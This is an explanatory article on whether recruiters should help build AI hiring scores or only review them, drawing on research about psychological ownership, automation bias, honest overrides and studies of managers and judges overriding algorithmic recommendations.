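# Should recruiters co-author AI hiring scores or only review them? The evidence on trust and honest overrides

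## What does it mean to co-author an AI hiring score, or to review one?

Many employers use software that gives each job applicant an *AI score*, which is a number, rank or label meant to predict or summarise how well that person fits the job. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers used the tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate and early-career posts, where applicants have little experience to show. The software scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and performance in games or psychometric tests, mostly before the applicant had dealt with anyone at the company.

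Recruiters usually make the final decision, but AI hiring tools differ in how much recruiters contribute to the score. In a *co-author design*, the recruiter helps produce the score by choosing criteria and weights, supplying examples, or entering a rating that counts towards the total. In a *reviewer design*, the recruiter receives a finished score and accepts or overrides it. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the score's recommendation. "Co-author" and "reviewer" are convenient labels rather than established research terms, and most products fall somewhere between the two.

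The difference would matter a lot if helping to produce the score changed how recruiters behave. People who feel that a score is partly their own, which psychologists call *psychological ownership*, might trust the tool more and be more open about its mistakes, but they might also defend it. No study seems to have randomly assigned recruiters to the two designs and then measured how honest their overrides were, so most of the evidence comes from related settings, such as forecasting experiments and audits of public services.

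### One hiring process, from criteria to offer

A company has one vacancy and expects several hundred applicants. Before it advertises, the recruiter and the hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee, agree on what the job requires. Someone then puts those requirements into a form the software can use, perhaps a list of skills with a weight for each. A recruiter who does this affects every applicant's score before any score exists, and so does any mistake the recruiter makes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes a fictional search for a senior engineer in which the danger at this stage is that the system silently turns a preference into a hard requirement.

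The company then gathers applicants, or "sources" them, through advertisements, referrals and searches of CV databases. Software can also rank people at this stage, and a recruiter can respond by searching for others by hand. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at the job site Jobindex analyse the job advertisement, assess the software's recommendations and supplement them with manual searches. These searches matter because, as Zhao and Wei point out, no later ranking can recover a qualified person whom the first search missed.

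Many application forms also contain yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country. Employers call these "kill questions" because the wrong answer ends the application. The questions apply a fixed rule and need no score, so recruiters influence the outcome through their choice of questions.

The tool now scores the remaining applicants. In some designs the recruiter adds a rating at this point. In others the recruiter can only check what information the tool had to work with. This check is useful because a low rating may not be an assessment of the applicant. Workday, a large maker of personnel software, warns that its tool may display "Low" when it could not calculate a score at all, for example because the application was not in English or the CV was in an unsupported file format.

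At the shortlist stage, the score starts to exclude people. A 2026 column in the trade publication Chief Talent Officer gives a hypothetical example with 600 applicants. The software removes 450 as weak matches, and the manager reviews the other 150, interviews eight and makes one offer. A recruiter can override a low score at this stage only if the 450 remain visible. In the column's account, a tool first summarises CVs and later ranks them. Somebody then sets a cut-off to cope with the volume, and eventually the cut-off triggers rejection emails, although nobody ever decided to hand over the decision. The ICO concludes that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions somewhere in the process, which means extra legal safeguards apply.

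Interviews give the recruiter evidence that the score lacked, since an applicant whose CV left out a required skill can say whether they have it. But software may score the interview too. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* describes newer products that conduct the interview, analyse the answers and present recruiters with a dashboard. By the offer stage, the recruiter can do little about the score except account for it. James Alan Miller, who wrote the article, wants employers to keep a record of the scoring settings, the recruiter's review, any overrides and the final human decision.

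### The forms between the two ends

Research on personnel selection already has names for several ways of sharing the work. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, separate *holistic* judgment, in which a person combines the evidence in their head, from *mechanical* judgment, in which a rule combines it. The rule is often a weighted sum,

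*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is the applicant's result on one measure and each *w* is the weight of that measure. The forms differ in who supplies the weights, who supplies the results, and who has the last word on *S*.

Setting the weights is close to co-authoring the score. In the tutorial's example, a candidate scores 4 on a cognitive ability test, 5 on a conscientiousness scale, 3 on a biographical questionnaire and 3 in a structured interview. The total is 15 with equal weights and 22 if the test and the interview count double. The same candidate ranks first of the five under both sets of weights, but two others switch ranks. One of them trails the other by 13 to 13.5 under equal weights and leads by 20.5 to 19.5 under the new ones.

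A recruiter can also rate the applicant as a whole and have the formula add that rating to the total. An overall rating of 3 raises the first candidate's total from 15 to 18. The rating is a second opinion if the recruiter enters it before seeing the formula's total. Once they have seen the total, it acts as an anchor, and their rating may partly repeat it.

Closer to the reviewer end, the rule produces a total, which the recruiter may then change. Meijer and colleagues imagine a decision maker who adds two points for a useful skill that the procedure never assessed. A designer can cap such changes, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey did with algorithmic forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). At the far end, the recruiter contributes nothing to the evaluation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hiring example of this kind, in which software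 rates recorded video interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit.

In *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021) had students predict applicants' first-year university grades under five procedures that cover most of this range. The students judged holistically, chose weights separately for each applicant, chose one set of weights for all applicants, adjusted a statistical model's predictions, or imagined using the model's predictions unchanged. Although the second and third procedures look alike, only the third constrains the person judging, because someone who picks new weights for every applicant can reach any conclusion that the applicant's results allow.

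The nearest established terms come from research on algorithms in general. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish *process control*, a say in how the tool is developed, from *outcome control*, the ability to appeal or modify its predictions. Setting weights is a kind of process control, and overriding a score is a kind of outcome control. The recruiter's own rating fits neither term well, because it is an input to the tool but changes only one applicant's score. Findings about either kind of control therefore apply only roughly to hiring tools.

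Some hiring products have recruiters help write the score, and others give them a finished score to review. In Talent Matching, a feature of the recruiting software Greenhouse, recruiters draw up a weighted list of qualifications before they see any match results. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* calls this list a calibration. Hirevire's customers set percentage weights with sliders that must total 100. The product described in Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* is a little closer to review. Customers write the criteria, the software marks each one as met, not met or undecided, and the human reviewers' ratings go into a separate average that the AI results do not affect. Workday's *Steps*, a set-up guide for administrators, describes a background process that compares the skills in each application with those in the vacancy, after which a finished score appears in the recruiter's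 list of candidates. These pages are evidence of what companies sell, not of whether it improves hiring.

The design can vary inside one company. Greenhouse's customers can let some users edit a calibration while others only view the scores, so one colleague co-authors a score that another only reviews. Recruiters can also contribute less when software writes the first draft, and those who approve it unread are co-authors in name only. Greenhouse offers an assistant that drafts the calibration from a plain description of the role. Metaview, another vendor, drafts a candidate profile that the recruiter edits and approves before the software rates anyone.

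### An applicant who scores 61.5

Suppose the tool gives an applicant 55 for experience, 60 for skills and 80 for a work sample, a short piece of the job done as a test. The weights are 50, 30 and 20 percent:

0.50 × 55 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 80 = 27.5 + 18 + 16 = 61.5

The cut-off is 65, so the score recommends rejection. What a recruiter can do about it depends on the design.

| What the design lets the recruiter do | What that means for this applicant |
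|---|---|
| Set the weights before applications arrive | Equal weights would have given exactly 65, a pass |
| Enter a rating that counts for a fifth of the total | A rating of 79 or more brings the total to at least 65 |
| Adjust the total by up to 2 points | 63.5 at most, still below the cut-off |
| Adjust the total by up to 5 points | 66.5 at most, enough to pass |
| Accept or override | The total stays at 61.5, but the recruiter can shortlist the applicant anyway |

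A reviewer may see only a score, such as 61.5, or a label such as "below cut-off". If they open the application and find the work sample impressive, they can shortlist the applicant, and the file then holds a score and a decision that disagree. A recruiter who set the weights also knows that experience, this applicant's weakest result, makes up half the total. Recruiters who had no part in the formula can still see some of what is behind a score. Workday, for example, can list the skills its software matched and those it failed to find.

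Knowing the weights also helps a recruiter decide what to check. Seven more points for experience would bring this applicant to 65, while the work sample score would have to rise from 80 to 97.5 to have the same effect. A recruiter with five minutes should therefore check whether the software misread the employment history.

The co-author may decide that work samples deserve more weight for this job in general and change the formula for everyone, which is different from changing it just to get this one applicant through. Products apply such changes differently. Metaview rates every application again, while HiringThing applies new criteria only to people who apply later. Two HiringThing applicants for the same job can therefore have totals from different formulas, so anyone who later examines an override needs to know which formula was used.

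### What makes an override honest

*Override honesty* has three parts. The recruiter overrides the score when, and only when, they judge it to be wrong; they record the real reason; and they do not hide the disagreement by altering inputs or weights.

A recruiter can fail the first part either by overriding the score or by accepting it. A recruiter who privately agrees with the score but shortlists the 61.5 applicant as a favour to the hiring manager has overridden dishonestly. A recruiter who thinks the applicant deserves an interview but lets the rejection stand because overrides attract questions is also dishonest in this sense. The second failure leaves no trace, because the file shows only a decision that matches the score.

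The second part concerns the record. Metaview advises recruiters to write one sentence on what the rating missed, tie it to a criterion, and hold off overriding if they can't. This is sensible, though it asks recruiters to wait when they have a real doubt they can't put into words. Rules about acceptable reasons could do more harm. Greenhouse describes overrides as corrections for missing or misread information, or for candidates who opted out of AI processing. That description doesn't clearly cover a recruiter who believes the software read everything correctly but weighted it badly, and that recruiter may be tempted to write down a reason that fits.

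Under the third part, raising the applicant's experience score from 55 to 62 is honest if the software overlooked a previous job, but dishonest if the recruiter wanted the applicant to pass and picked a number that would make that happen. The arithmetic is the same either way. A co-author can hide a disagreement in more places than a reviewer, who can only disagree openly.

An honest override can still be a mistake, because the recruiter may sincerely think the work sample is outstanding but be wrong about what it predicts. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people don't follow, does not measure honesty, since it is zero both for a recruiter who agrees with every score and for one who disagrees but has given up arguing.

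### Trust, reliance and the two familiar errors

Studies often measure only what recruiters think of a tool or only what they do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude, which researchers commonly measure by asking people, and *reliance* as behaviour, which they can observe when people accept or reject advice. The two don't always match, since a recruiter may say in a survey that the scores are unreliable but follow them anyway because 300 applications are waiting.

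Researchers usually call reliance "appropriate" when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance. If the 61.5 applicant would have done the job well, a recruiter who follows the score over-relies on it, even after careful thought. Measuring reliance this way requires a known right answer, which is rarely available in hiring. Most of the measurements also come from people unlike recruiters, since 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

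*Algorithm aversion*, a term Dietvorst and colleagues coined in 2015, is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than people. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that, in experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it still beat human judgment. It also cites a review by Burton and colleagues that traces aversion to five sources, including false expectations, weak incentives and a lack of perceived control. The case for co-author designs starts from the last of these, because recruiters who ignore good scores when they have no say in them might use those scores if they helped shape them.

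*Automation bias* is the opposite error, which Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, people don't consult contrary evidence that is easy to reach, as when a recruiter rejects the 61.5 applicant without opening the work sample. In the strong form, people know of the evidence and follow the system anyway, as when a recruiter has read the work sample, knows that it contradicts the score, and still rejects the applicant. If this second recruiter also believes the score is wrong, the rejection breaks the first condition of override honesty. The first recruiter breaks none of the three conditions, having formed no judgment to suppress, so a tool's mistakes could go uncorrected even if all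 its users are honest.

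## Why might owning the score make overrides more honest, or less?

The argument for co-authoring is that it makes recruiters more likely to notice a wrong score and more willing to say so. Recruiters who chose the criteria know what the score measures, so they can tell when it is wrong. They also feel responsible for the score, so they check it. The formula already includes what they know about the job, so fewer scores need correcting. Because they can change the formula openly, they have less reason to work around it, for example by editing an applicant's details until the total passes.

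### Where a feeling of ownership comes from

The link between authorship and responsibility draws on a theory from management research that Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2001) published as *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations*. In an earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, they argue that people can come to feel that an idea or a piece of work is theirs, just as they do with a house. This feeling develops when people control something, come to know it intimately, or invest themselves in it. A gardener who has worked the same plot for years feels that it is theirs, even if someone else owns it.

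A recruiter who sets weights controls part of the score, learns how it behaves, and may have spent an afternoon arguing about it with the hiring manager. In their working paper, Pierce and colleagues think that creating something is perhaps the most powerful way to invest oneself in it. They also expect people to feel more ownership when they participate in decisions and less when procedures are centralised and formal, so recruiters would feel less ownership of a score that arrives finished from a vendor. They offered these ideas as propositions for other researchers to test. They also note that a manager with strong feelings of ownership may refuse to share information or authority.

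More recent work on AI suggests that some contributions create much more ownership than others. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites a study by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when the software merely personalised it. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that a language model had written for them, and how much ownership they felt predicted whether they later acted. A recruiter who approves criteria drafted by an assistant may therefore feel little ownership of the resulting score. But survey respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) attributed their sense of ownership partly to rejecting bad outputs and learning from them. Reviewers do that too, so they might come to feel ownership of a tool if their overrides improve it.

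Recruiters might also accept a score without feeling that they own it. Psychologists who study procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result, argue that people accept a decision more readily if they had a say beforehand, even when it goes against them. They call this having a *voice*. A recruiter who argued for giving work samples more weight, and lost, might still think the final formula fair. That could make the recruiter less inclined to work around the score, but respect for the process could also lead them to leave a wrong score in place.

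People may not need to help write a score to feel responsible for its consequences. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever people chose. People left with one action felt less responsible than everyone else, but responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues consider that option a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone.

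On this evidence, a reviewer with a real power to override might feel about as responsible as someone with far more control. Nobody in the experiment helped design the AI, so it didn't test whether doing so would have made people feel more responsible. The experiment does suggest that an override button matters little to a recruiter who believes the hiring manager will reverse every override.

### Why authors might defend a bad score

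People who made a choice tend to judge its results kindly. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had 298 business students evaluate a store manager whose results had been poor for two years. Some had earlier picked this manager from three candidates, and the others learned that a predecessor had done so. Those who had picked the manager themselves gave better evaluations, recommended bigger pay rises and forecast higher sales.

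That experiment could not show whether the students who had chosen were too kind or the others too harsh. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, added expert grades for comparison. Participants playing managers read six candidates' answers to a short personality questionnaire and recommended one for hiring. Each manager then received three employees: the candidate they had recommended, one they had passed over, and one they had no part in choosing. All three answered two questions about a business case, and the manager graded their answers from 0 to 100. Three experts graded the same answers without knowing who had written them or how the writer had been hired.

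In all four versions of the experiment, managers either overrated the person they had picked or underrated the one they had passed over. The bias appeared even in the version that paid managers according to how closely they matched the experts. Managers who did better at the task themselves were, if anything, more biased. This is some evidence against the claim that understanding protects against defensiveness, although understanding a business case is different from understanding a scoring formula.

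In both experiments, the managers were defending their choice of a person, whereas a recruiter who co-authors a score would be defending a rule. *Blind in one eye* (Baer and Brown, 2012) is a little closer to the recruiter's situation, with two experiments on ownership of ideas. People who felt that an idea was theirs welcomed suggestions that added to it and avoided ones that took something away. If recruiters behave the same way, they will happily add a criterion for a missing skill but resist removing a ten-years'-experience requirement they wrote, even when it keeps producing bad scores.

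Co-authoring can also cost independence when nobody feels defensive at all. Suppose the recruiter's own rating *R* counts for a fifth of the total and the tool's result *T* makes up the rest:

*S* = 0.8*T* + 0.2*R*, so *R* − *S* = 0.8(*R* − *T*).

The gap between the recruiter's rating and the total is a fifth smaller than the gap between that rating and the tool's score, although neither assessment has changed. A recruiter's rating of 79 raises the applicant's score from 61.5 to the cut-off of 65, which reduces the gap from 17.5 points to 14. The applicant passes without an override, and unless the file keeps both the tool's score and the recruiter's rating, it will look to a later auditor as if the recruiter agreed with the score.

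Setting the weights can also make it harder for recruiters to spot errors in the score. A recruiter who wrongly believes that long experience makes a good salesperson will give experience a large weight. When the most experienced applicants then come out on top, the ranking will look right to that recruiter, who is judging it by the same belief used to set the weights. A colleague with different beliefs might notice the mistake.

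### What a separate reviewer adds

Under the accounting rule of separation of duties, whoever requests a payment should not also approve it. Having recruiters review AI hiring scores without co-authoring them applies the same idea. These recruiters have no formula of their own to defend, and their overrides leave a clear record.

Having someone in a separate role review the score doesn't guarantee independence, though. Employees in Angelovski and colleagues' experiment also graded one another, and in three of the four versions they favoured the colleague the manager had picked over the one the manager had passed over. They gave the manager's choice more weight than the answers they were grading. A recruiter who knows the hiring manager wrote the criteria might defer in the same way. Hiding who wrote them could help, but in a small company everyone will know anyway.

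How clear the record is also depends on what reviewers write down. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways among defendants with identical risk scores. The state did not require judges to give reasons that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers later analysed many cases together. Lumbroso proposes that people record what would have reversed each important decision. A recruiter might write, "I shortlisted her because the software missed four years at her last employer; without those years I would have rejected her." The recruiter could still be making this up, but someone else can check the CV and see how the recruiter treated similar applicants. A note such as "strong candidate" can't be checked this way. Lumbroso's examples are illustrations about delegating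 work to AI systems, so they don't show that such notes make people more honest.

The hiring-software company Sapia.ai argues in *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for AI in hiring* that reviewers who face tens of thousands of applicants will rubber-stamp the scores. At three minutes each, 10,000 applicants would take 500 hours to review. The company wants experts to act as "architects" who build their knowledge into the system before anyone applies. It sells a product on that basis, but the arithmetic is fair. However, many of its architects are organisational psychologists and other specialists, so recruiters at the company's customers could still mainly be reviewing somebody else's score.

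### Oversight on paper

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) offers the most thorough critique of the reviewer's role. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which they mostly cannot. In the studies Green reviews, people often reject good advice and accept bad advice, explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. The reviewer's role is also odd because organisations usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

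Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. Green says that if officials wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it, and if it ignores something important, they should add it. This gives some support to co-authoring, which at least lets a recruiter repair the formula instead of correcting its results one applicant at a time. But Green's own solution is to require agencies to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before they start. Before relying on recruiters to catch errors, an employer that followed the same logic would test whether they do.

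Some of the guidance Green reviews could even encourage dishonest overrides. Under this guidance, regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An employer that takes this seriously may want to see enough overrides, and recruiters who know this can override scores even when they don't think the scores are wrong.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the phrase "human in the loop". The title, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a person without saying what the person does. Wilson and colleagues point out that in a real control loop, information flows from a machine to a person and instructions flow back. Most decision systems have no such return path. In hiring, an override typically changes the outcome for one applicant but not the formula. Wilson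 and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. Vendors of co-author designs should have to answer the same questions, because a recruiter who moves a slider that barely alters the ranking has no more real influence than one who approves every score by routine.

### Blame without power

An ineffective reviewer may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the human "crumple zone" protects the technology at the operator's expense. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, newspapers blamed human error. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because the control room had no direct indicator of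 a crucial water level and the readings they did have misled them. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Recruiters could be blamed in the same way if a tool screens out qualified applicants and the recruiter's name is on every rejection.

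Fear of blame could make overrides less honest. A recruiter who follows a score can point to it if the new employee turns out badly, whereas one who overrode it has left written evidence of ignoring a warning. Legal scholars have made this prediction about judges, and *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested it on members of the American public. Participants read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison, so the judge had either followed or rejected the advice.

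The 2,765 people in the first study blamed a judge slightly more for following the algorithm (by about 9 percent of the scale) or defying it (by about 6 percent) than for deciding alone. The prediction was that following it would reduce blame and defying it would increase blame. The two increases didn't differ significantly from each other, and blame didn't differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. In a second study of 1,423 people, neither increase was significant. Participants who trusted experts most did blame a defiant judge more than those who trusted experts least. People also seemed to blame a judge who agreed with the algorithm for handing over a decision that was the judge's to make, though Ozer and colleagues are cautious about that analysis.

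So following an algorithm didn't protect the judge in the story from blame, but real judges may not know that. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions cited by Ozer and colleagues, Albright suggests that judges follow lenient recommendations partly because they expect to share the blame. Whether recruiters override honestly likewise depends on what they expect, and they answer to hiring managers and company lawyers rather than to the general public. The judge in the story also had full authority over the decision, so the experiments provide little evidence about Elish's operators, who had very little authority.

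Other experiments give the crumple zone partial support. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. They assigned a human team member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined being that team member. Perhaps a human partner can share the blame in a way an AI can't, whereas a judge outranks any adviser. If so, a recruiter who co-authors a score with software may carry more of the blame than one who works on it with a colleague.

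Holding someone less responsible doesn't always mean punishing them less, though. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people held decision-makers slightly less responsible when they followed a human's advice than when they followed an AI's, but did not punish them any less. Studies comparing blame for humans and machines also disagree. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both drivers of a shared car made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

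### What each side predicts

Both sides can expect co-authors to override the score less often, either because it already includes what they know or because they are defending it. Both can also expect co-authors to report more trust in the score. It would therefore be hard to tell which side is right from a study that measured only override rates and trust. The two sides disagree about which overrides co-authors make and what they write down.

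| Co-authors compared with reviewers | If ownership helps | If ownership hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Lower, because fewer scores need correcting | Lower, because authors defend the score or change its inputs instead |
| Accuracy of overrides | Higher, because authors know where the formula is weak | Lower, because authors miss errors that come from their own criteria |
| Recorded reasons | Specific, and willing to admit "I set this weight too high" | Vague or missing, with some disagreements hidden in ratings and weights |
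| Trust | Higher, but it falls when the tool makes mistakes | Higher, and it stays high after mistakes |

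## How can anyone tell whether an override was right or honest?

The override rate is the easiest thing to measure about overrides, but it is little help in judging whether they are any good. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants and gets 50 of them wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 50 scores, and another overrides 50 at random. Since one score in twenty is wrong, the second reviewer corrects an average of 2.5 errors and overturns 47.5 scores that were right. Both reviewers agree with the tool 95 percent of the time, a figure that also appears in an audit of a public-service tool in Spain.

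| | Reviewer who knows | Reviewer who guesses | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong scores overridden, of 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Right scores overridden, of 950 | 0 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 95 | 50 |

Using the reviewer who guesses is worse than using no reviewer. An employer that tracked only the agreement rate couldn't tell the two reviewers apart.

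The difference shows up only when we count overrides of wrong scores and right scores separately. The reviewer who knows overrides all of the wrong scores and none of the right ones, while the one who guesses overrides 5 percent of each. Calculating those percentages requires knowing which scores were wrong. That knowledge is scarce even in the courts, where researchers have studied overrides for years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on algorithmic advice to judges and found that judges often override it, but found little evidence on when their overrides improve decisions.

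### The applicants an employer never sees again

To know which scores were wrong, an employer would need to know how every applicant would have done in the job, but it learns this only for the people it hires. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A "label" is the outcome a model tries to predict.

This problem makes some overrides harder to check than others. If a recruiter hires someone with a low score, the company eventually sees how that person performs, but it doesn't learn whether turning down someone with a high score was a mistake. It also can't see the mistake when a recruiter wrongly accepts a low score. Once the company has rejected the applicant who scored 61.5 in the earlier example, that person works somewhere else, and nothing in the file suggests that the score was wrong.

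Even the outcomes a company does see can mislead it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a male hiring manager who feels threatened by very competent women and so hires women only if their interviews were below average. If the company keeps no record of the interviews, anyone who compares its male and female employees may find that the women perform worse. A tool that marks women down would then look accurate, although the data only reflect which women he hired.

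In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compared résumé-screening algorithms with the recruiters of a Fortune 500 company. Their data had selective labels, meaning that it showed whether an applicant would get the job only if the recruiters had granted an interview. One of their solutions was to estimate the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. By that estimate, the company would have hired 32 percent of the people a conventional algorithm chose for interview, compared with 10 percent of those its recruiters chose. This method works only if the recruiters had no important information beyond the résumé, which is plausible here because they hadn't met the applicants.

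Li and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't need this assumption. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. The few applicants whom strict screeners let through did no better at interview than the many whom lenient screeners let through, although they should have done better if the strict screeners could spot talent. But the recruiters never saw the algorithms' scores, so they weren't overriding them. "Success" here also means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, which is partly another human judgment.

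An employer can also fill in the missing outcomes by interviewing people it would otherwise have turned away. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company that did this when hiring software engineers. An algorithm overrode experienced screeners at random, so some candidates they had rejected were interviewed anyway. The interviews were double-blind. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14 percent more likely to pass and receive an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. An employer could use the same method to check its recruiters' overrides of an algorithm, but it would have to interview some applicants its recruiters don't want.

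### Managers who hired against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) comes closest to studying overrides in ordinary hiring. It uses data from 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm used their answers to rate them green (about 48 percent of applicants), yellow (32 percent) or red (20 percent). The 445 managers, whom the test's supplier calls recruiters, saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

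The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This measure is crude but suits these firms, because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. The test was clearly useful by this measure, because workers stayed about 25 percent longer once a location had introduced it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions that the manager could have made:

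exception rate = [*Y*ₕ × *G*ᵤ + *R*ₕ × (*G*ᵤ + *Y*ᵤ)] / maximum possible,

where *G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, *h* means hired and *u* means unhired. Imagine five green, three yellow and two red applicants for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and one yellow leaves three greens unhired, which makes three exceptions. The worst possible choice, both reds and one yellow, would have made 19. The exception rate is 3/19, or about 16 percent. Without the division, managers would look more or less obedient simply because of who had applied. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

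Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. They should have ended up with better ones if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Compared with others at the same location, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher had hires who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test, and each extra standard deviation in their exception rate cancelled more than half of the average improvement.

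The researchers tested several innocent explanations for this pattern. One is that some managers made more exceptions because their green applicants happened to be weak. If so, each exception should still have been a good choice compared with the person it displaced. Selective labels usually make that comparison impossible, but the same firm hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than that yellow, although this estimate is imprecise. Among applicants passed over for a red, greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the red and yellows about 12 percent longer.

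Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

The data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager hires a yellow one, the records show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The results held up in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, but such cases can't be ruled out. The managers also did not supervise the people they hired, and the work was simple and solitary. Recruiters who fill complex jobs may know more about applicants that a test can't measure. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said that the pattern was an average and did not hold for every manager.

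### Judges who did better or worse than the algorithm

People depart from recommendations either because they think the tool has ranked the cases wrongly, or because they accept the ranking but want a stricter or looser cut-off. A recruiter who shortlists everyone above 60 when the cut-off is 65 will override many recommendations without disputing any of the scores.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to separate the two in bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, which they call misconduct, and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

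The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them would do exactly as well as the algorithm, so only a different ranking can make a judge do better or worse.

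Selective labels are a problem here too, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. Angelova and colleagues solved this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when released, including those a stricter judge would have detained. For each judge, the researchers plotted the defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate, then extended the line to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. Without random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

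With it, an estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, but that estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 14 points, against 6 points for the 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Their success wasn't just luck, since a judge's results in the first half of the cases predicted the results in the second half fairly well.

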